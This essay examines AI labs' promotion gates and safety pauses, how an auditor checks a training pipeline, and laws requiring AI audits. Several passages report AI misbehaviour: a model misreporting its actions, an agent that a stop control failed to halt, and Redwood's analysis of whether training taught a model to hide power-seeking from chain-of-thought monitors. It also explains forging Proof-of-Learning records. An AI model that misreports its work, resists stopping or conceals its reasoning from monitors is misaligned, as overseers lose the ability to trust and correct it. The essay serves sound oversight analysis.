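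It is hard to tell how much this shows, because the gate held in a case where safety and commercial interest mostly agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own actions is a poor product as well as a risk, and the model's predecessor was less than a month old. A tougher test would be a model that customers badly want, that does better than the current model on everything they notice, and that fails only a safety check. None of the four cases clearly fits.

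### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Written promises to stop used to be standard in developers' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient.

Anthropic has since weakened its version. The third edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

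A serious argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, a less careful one may end up with the most capable model. But the change makes the gate depend on something other than the model's safety. The clinic's equivalent would be a rule that a candidate must flag 90% of urgent messages unless a nearby clinic is about to release a better classifier. A candidate could then fail one month and pass the next on the same evidence because a competitor had caught up. Developers are also most tempted to continue when they face competition, so the change removes the promise to stop when it would be most useful.

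Anthropic still stops at times, even without the promise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch, says that the company delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. The delay was longer than OpenAI's August or September halt. But because it was voluntary, outsiders can't predict when the next one will come, or tell when one should have come and didn't.

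*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes that year's version of Google DeepMind's framework, under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework was more specific and called for a halt at the Critical level. A response plan can be stricter or more lenient than that, depending on who writes it. At both companies, and at Anthropic, whose own officers decided on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, the people with the final say all worked for the developer or sat on its board.

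### Who should hold the gate

The case against leaving developers in charge of their own gates starts with incentives. Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and stopping it would cost the developer $100 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so the run should stop. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss from continuing is $50 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so even honest and competent people can make the wrong decision.

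Competition makes it harder to stop a training run. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the interviewer in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the leading companies are locked in a race, and that all of them say they want to do it the right way. She approved of OpenAI's decision to take more time but doubted whether companies with a rival close behind would weigh the risks as the public would want. She also said there is no settled science of building such systems safely, so the companies are improvising. That limits promotion gates, because a gate can't be more reliable than its tests.

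David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, which argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear and works with far less redundancy than aviation or nuclear power. One of his examples is a stop control that failed to stop an agent. The dates of OpenAI's pauses mostly fit his description. Robinson considers culture more important than specific rules. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi agrees that people determined to get around rules will manage it. He directs some of the criticism at Anthropic too, though he thinks it takes more care over its culture.

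Outsiders also have trouble finding out who is responsible for the gate. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed severe risks. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), a company spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for each risk area reported to Jain. Both descriptions could fit the same reorganisation, and the public can't tell how much independence the reviewers lost, if any.

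The developers accept much of this. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and calls for compulsory national requirements with independent assessment. In the meantime, he says, OpenAI will slow or stop work it can't make safe, as it has done before. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could see whether a review took place, but the promise, as reported, doesn't include the power to block a run.

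Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects a coordinated slowdown. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and he points to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face. Liability would correct the arithmetic above if developers really had to pay for the damage. It works badly when the harm exceeds a company's total assets, because no court can collect the rest.

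OpenAI's latest proposal is meant to keep careful developers from falling behind their competitors. InfoCom reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how capable models may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit, and the test at the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. If every developer faced the same limit, none would be at a disadvantage for stopping there. OpenAI complains that it paused its training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

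The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The suggested metric, which combines perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) with other evaluations, is also weak for rivals who distrust each other. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

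## How an auditor checks the pipeline

An auditor with access to the pipeline can check how a developer produced a published score, which an outsider can't verify from the number alone. Suppose a company now runs the clinic's pipeline at 20 clinics, producing 1,040 candidate models a year. It hires an engineer who didn't help build the pipeline to review the records and repeat some of the work.

### The steps of an audit

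1. The auditor draws a random sample of candidates, with separate draws for released and rejected ones. She needs the release log and a second list that the engineers don't maintain, such as the bills for computing time. If the bills include a training job that isn't in the log, she has found a failure before opening a single file. The rejected candidates matter because the gate may block good classifiers, and because a rejected file could be running on a server anyway.

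2. She traces each sampled candidate to its data and code. This requires read access to the stored training messages, the code and the base model, so she will probably have to work on the company's own computers. She recomputes each digest and compares it with the signed build statement. A mismatch is a failure. If the company has deleted the messages to protect patients' privacy, she should record that release as unverified, not as passed.

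3. She recomputes the gate's decision. This is the cheapest step, since it needs only the policy, the signed results and the public keys. She should write her own short program from the written policy, because the gate's code would repeat its own bugs. If the policy requires 371 flagged messages and the gate released a candidate with 368, or one with no result for Portuguese, the failure is obvious.

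4. She reruns the evaluation, which requires the classifier, the gold set and the scoring code. The clinic's classifier gives the same answer every time, so a recorded 374 that becomes 361 means that the record is wrong or describes a different file. A language model's answers vary, so she would repeat its test several times and check whether the recorded score is within the usual range. She can also bring 200 freshly labelled messages of her own. At 90% accuracy they have a margin of about 4 points, but nobody can have tuned the classifier to them.

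5. She reads every override and every policy change, because there are few of them and they are the likeliest places to find trouble. She needs the override log, the policy's version history and interviews with the people who approved the changes. A failure might look like this: somebody lowers the threshold to 365 on Friday, a candidate with 368 passes on Monday, and the threshold returns to 371 on Tuesday. Every change could carry a valid signature.

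6. She asks for a planted defect. She chooses it herself and gives it to one person with permission to start a trial run, with the release step disconnected. The engineers who watch the pipeline don't know when it will come. If nothing stops the candidate, a check is broken. Success means much less, because one defect caught out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below 95%.

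### How many releases to check

The auditor can calculate her sample size in the same way as the engineers did for planted defects. If 5% of releases broke a rule, a random sample of 59 would contain none of them less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). If she checks 59 releases and finds no exception, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

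| Claim about the exception rate | Releases to check, all without an exception |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.2% | 1,497 |

One exception among the 59 raises the limit to about 7.8%. The auditor could have planned from the start to check 93 releases and allow one exception, which also supports a rate below 5%. But if she extends the sample to 93 only after finding an exception in the first 59, a pipeline with a 5% exception rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing, because it gets a second try.

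A single clinic has at most 52 releases a year, so each one checked is a larger share of the total. An auditor who checks 33 of the 52 and finds no exceptions can say, with the same confidence, that there were at most two among all 52.

A clean sample of 59 is still compatible with about 50 improper releases among 1,000. If a manager deliberately forced through one improper release out of 1,040, the sample would have less than a 6% chance of including it, so the auditor reads all the overrides. The calculation assumes that she recognises every exception she sees. If she would overlook half of them, the same clean sample supports only the conclusion that the rate is below about 10%. The result applies only to last year's releases, and it doesn't show that the released classifiers were any good, because all 59 releases could have complied with a bad rule.

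### Whether training can be repeated

None of these steps repeats the training, so the auditor still depends on a signed statement that the recorded data and code produced this model. The clinic's classifier is small enough for her to retrain, and with the same seed, hardware and software versions, she should get the same file or one very close to it. In practice this often fails. Most of the public pipeline stages that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun did not run properly.

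A seed fixes the random choices in training, but not the order of the arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. If the machine adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors divide a long sum among many small units and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Each training step builds on the last, so a difference in the final digit can grow until two runs have clearly different parameters. Changing the type of processor or the number of machines can have the same effect. Software can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training somewhat.

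Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model samples its answers at random, a grader may score the same answer differently the next time, and a website the agent used may have changed. An exact replay needs a log of all this. Replaying all of a frontier training run would also cost about as much as the original run.

A partial rerun takes less compute than a full one. Suppose the developer's saved checkpoints divide a run into 100 intervals. The auditor picks five at random, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, follows the recorded steps and compares her result with the next checkpoint. This takes 5% of the compute of a full rerun. If the developer falsified 20 intervals, she has a 68% chance of picking at least one of them, but if it falsified only one, her chance is 5%.

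Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a formal scheme in *Proof-of-Learning*. The scheme is meant to let a model's owner prove who trained it, for instance in a dispute with somebody who copied the file. During training, the owner saves checkpoints, the settings and a list of which examples went into each step. The verifier checks that the starting parameters look random, replays the steps that changed the parameters most, and accepts the proof if each replay ends close enough to the saved checkpoint, allowing for rounding. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

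Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) soon refuted that argument in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They showed that a forger can start from the finished model, invent the intermediate checkpoints, and adjust the training examples until they seem to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This takes much less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the scheme's inventors, argued that stricter settings could defeat the existing attacks, but presented new attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. For example, if the verifier replays only the largest steps, a forger can carry out those steps honestly and invent the rest. They concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works. In an audit, the possible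 forger is the developer, who might want to leave a batch of data out of the record.

Later schemes avoid the tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme in which the developer computes with extra precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. An auditor with a different type of processor can then reproduce the training exactly, though this means redoing the computation. The scheme worked on three types of Nvidia processor for an image model and a small version of GPT-2, an early language model.

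A zero-knowledge proof removes that burden by letting the developer prove that it followed the stated procedure without revealing the data or the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. That model is tiny by frontier standards, so for now an auditor of a large developer has to rely on partial reruns and protected records.

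### Auditing an argument

Some safety claims depend on an argument that an auditor can't recompute. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's chain-of-thought report is a good example of how to check one. It examines OpenAI's conclusion that the grading accident probably did little harm to monitoring.

Besides reporting similar grader scores and a steady monitorability measure, OpenAI described experiments in which various amounts of training on chains of thought did not change the properties tested. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood considers this evidence compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

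Redwood then looked for harmful effects that would have produced the same evidence. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it. The average scores would hardly move, and the monitorability measure might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be as readable as before. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so this scenario involves 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives 150 in a million, which is a slip in the multiplication.)

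In a second scenario, the reasoning shifts 1% of the affected scores by one point out of ten. OpenAI's comparison might have missed that. It tested whether graders with and without the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. If those two already disagree on 3% of scores, disagreement on another 1% is hard to detect.

Such small effects could matter because the training run was so large. Redwood suggests that even a tiny share of the run may involve more training than almost any published experiment on the question, but OpenAI keeps the run's size secret for commercial reasons. Redwood overstated the affected share tenfold in the first scenario, which weakens this point there but doesn't refute it.

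Redwood's verdict depends on how one treats the missing information:

- If the gaps would probably turn out in OpenAI's favour, the conclusion looks very reasonable.
- If one ignores claims that come without evidence, the case is somewhat weaker. OpenAI's staff told Redwood, for instance, that the first scenario was unlikely but couldn't share the reason.
- If OpenAI might have chosen what to report in order to persuade readers, the report is "absolutely not convincing".

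Redwood's assessment is closest to the second reading. Redwood says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught them to hide worrying goals or similar things.

An auditor should state which of these readings she used. The harshest seems right for anything the client could have shown her in confidence but didn't. Asking helped in this case, because OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding to its report before publication. Redwood also named evidence that would narrow the remaining gap, including experiments on rare statements about misaligned goals and a direct measure of how much of the variation in reward came from the reasoning.

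### Who requires these checks

Auditing a process means checking that the developer follows its own procedures and that those procedures work. It differs from testing a model, which means running the model and measuring what it does. Laws and standards often require only one of the two.

US banks have had guidance on validating and auditing models since 2011, when regulators issued the letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators examine a model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes, generally before its first use. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, usually without repeating the validators' work. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts with enough independence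 to be objective and enough standing to get things changed.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers ordinary classifiers but excludes generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on both of these excluded types.

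ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires a management system that includes risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify that system, but the certificate doesn't mean that any particular model passed a test. OpenAI writes that the standard informs its approach, which is a weaker claim than being certified.

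The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor for yearly process audits from 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier laws of California and New York contain no such requirement.

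The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, so the audit should cover promotion gates. But the developer sets its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require the auditor to run the model. The developer publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days and also sends the state a redacted copy.

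Two California laws from September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. The first, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out such audits. They may not evaluate their own work, and they must report any important gaps in the access they were given. The second, SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and explicitly makes their use optional for developers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit" and expects more requirements to follow (MLex, 2026).

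The EU's AI Act puts more weight on testing the model. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, to check compliance when documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model and its source code, and providers that refuse risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026, but they don't include regular visits.

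The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for a regular review of the process. OpenAI says it will assess its framework at least once every 12 months and "may" seek outside input on risks and safeguards.

The one-page White House accord of September 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) promises independent assessments of whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Planting a defect would be a natural way to check this. But the accord is voluntary, and it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

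| Source of the duty | Audit of the process | Test of the model | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Internal audit, where the bank uses it | Validation by the bank | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal audits; outside certification is optional | No set test | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit | Developer assesses risks under its own framework | Yes |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited | None | Yes, for auditors |
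| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can demand documents | Provider must test the riskiest models; Commission can also do so | Yes |
| White House accord | Outside assessment of controls | Company monitors its own models | No |

### Whether audits only certify paperwork

Critics of audits worry that a developer can pass by keeping tidy records. Under the Illinois law, a developer with weak thresholds could pass by following them carefully. Cooley (2026), a law firm, is more optimistic and sees a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. The law's text partly supports this view, since it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, but an auditor could write that assessment from interviews and policy documents alone. A requirement that the auditor rerun an evaluation or plant a defect would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork, and a regulator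 could require both without deciding what the thresholds should be.

Audits can also depend on the client's goodwill. Redwood could review OpenAI's report early because OpenAI chose to share it. Illinois gives auditors a legal right of access to everything reasonably necessary, but lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on their premises. Those restrictions may be reasonable for secret model files, but an auditor who can't keep her calculations will struggle to defend a finding that the client disputes. California's rule on reporting gaps is of limited help, because the report goes to the client and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

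Payment can also bias the auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result and any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired for the next year's audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking employment with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting it only during the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do that work.

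Good evidence on audit quality comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Pollution measurements are also easier to repeat than assessments of "substantial compliance" with a safety framework.

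None of the American AI laws described here assigns auditors this way. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal draft bill under which the government would license auditors, but developers would still hire them. California's registry could make random assignment fairly easy, and a second auditor could repeat a few of the first one's checks.

A law can also fail to produce audits. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it. The Illinois law leaves less room for such discretion, because revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how much an employer relies on a hiring tool.
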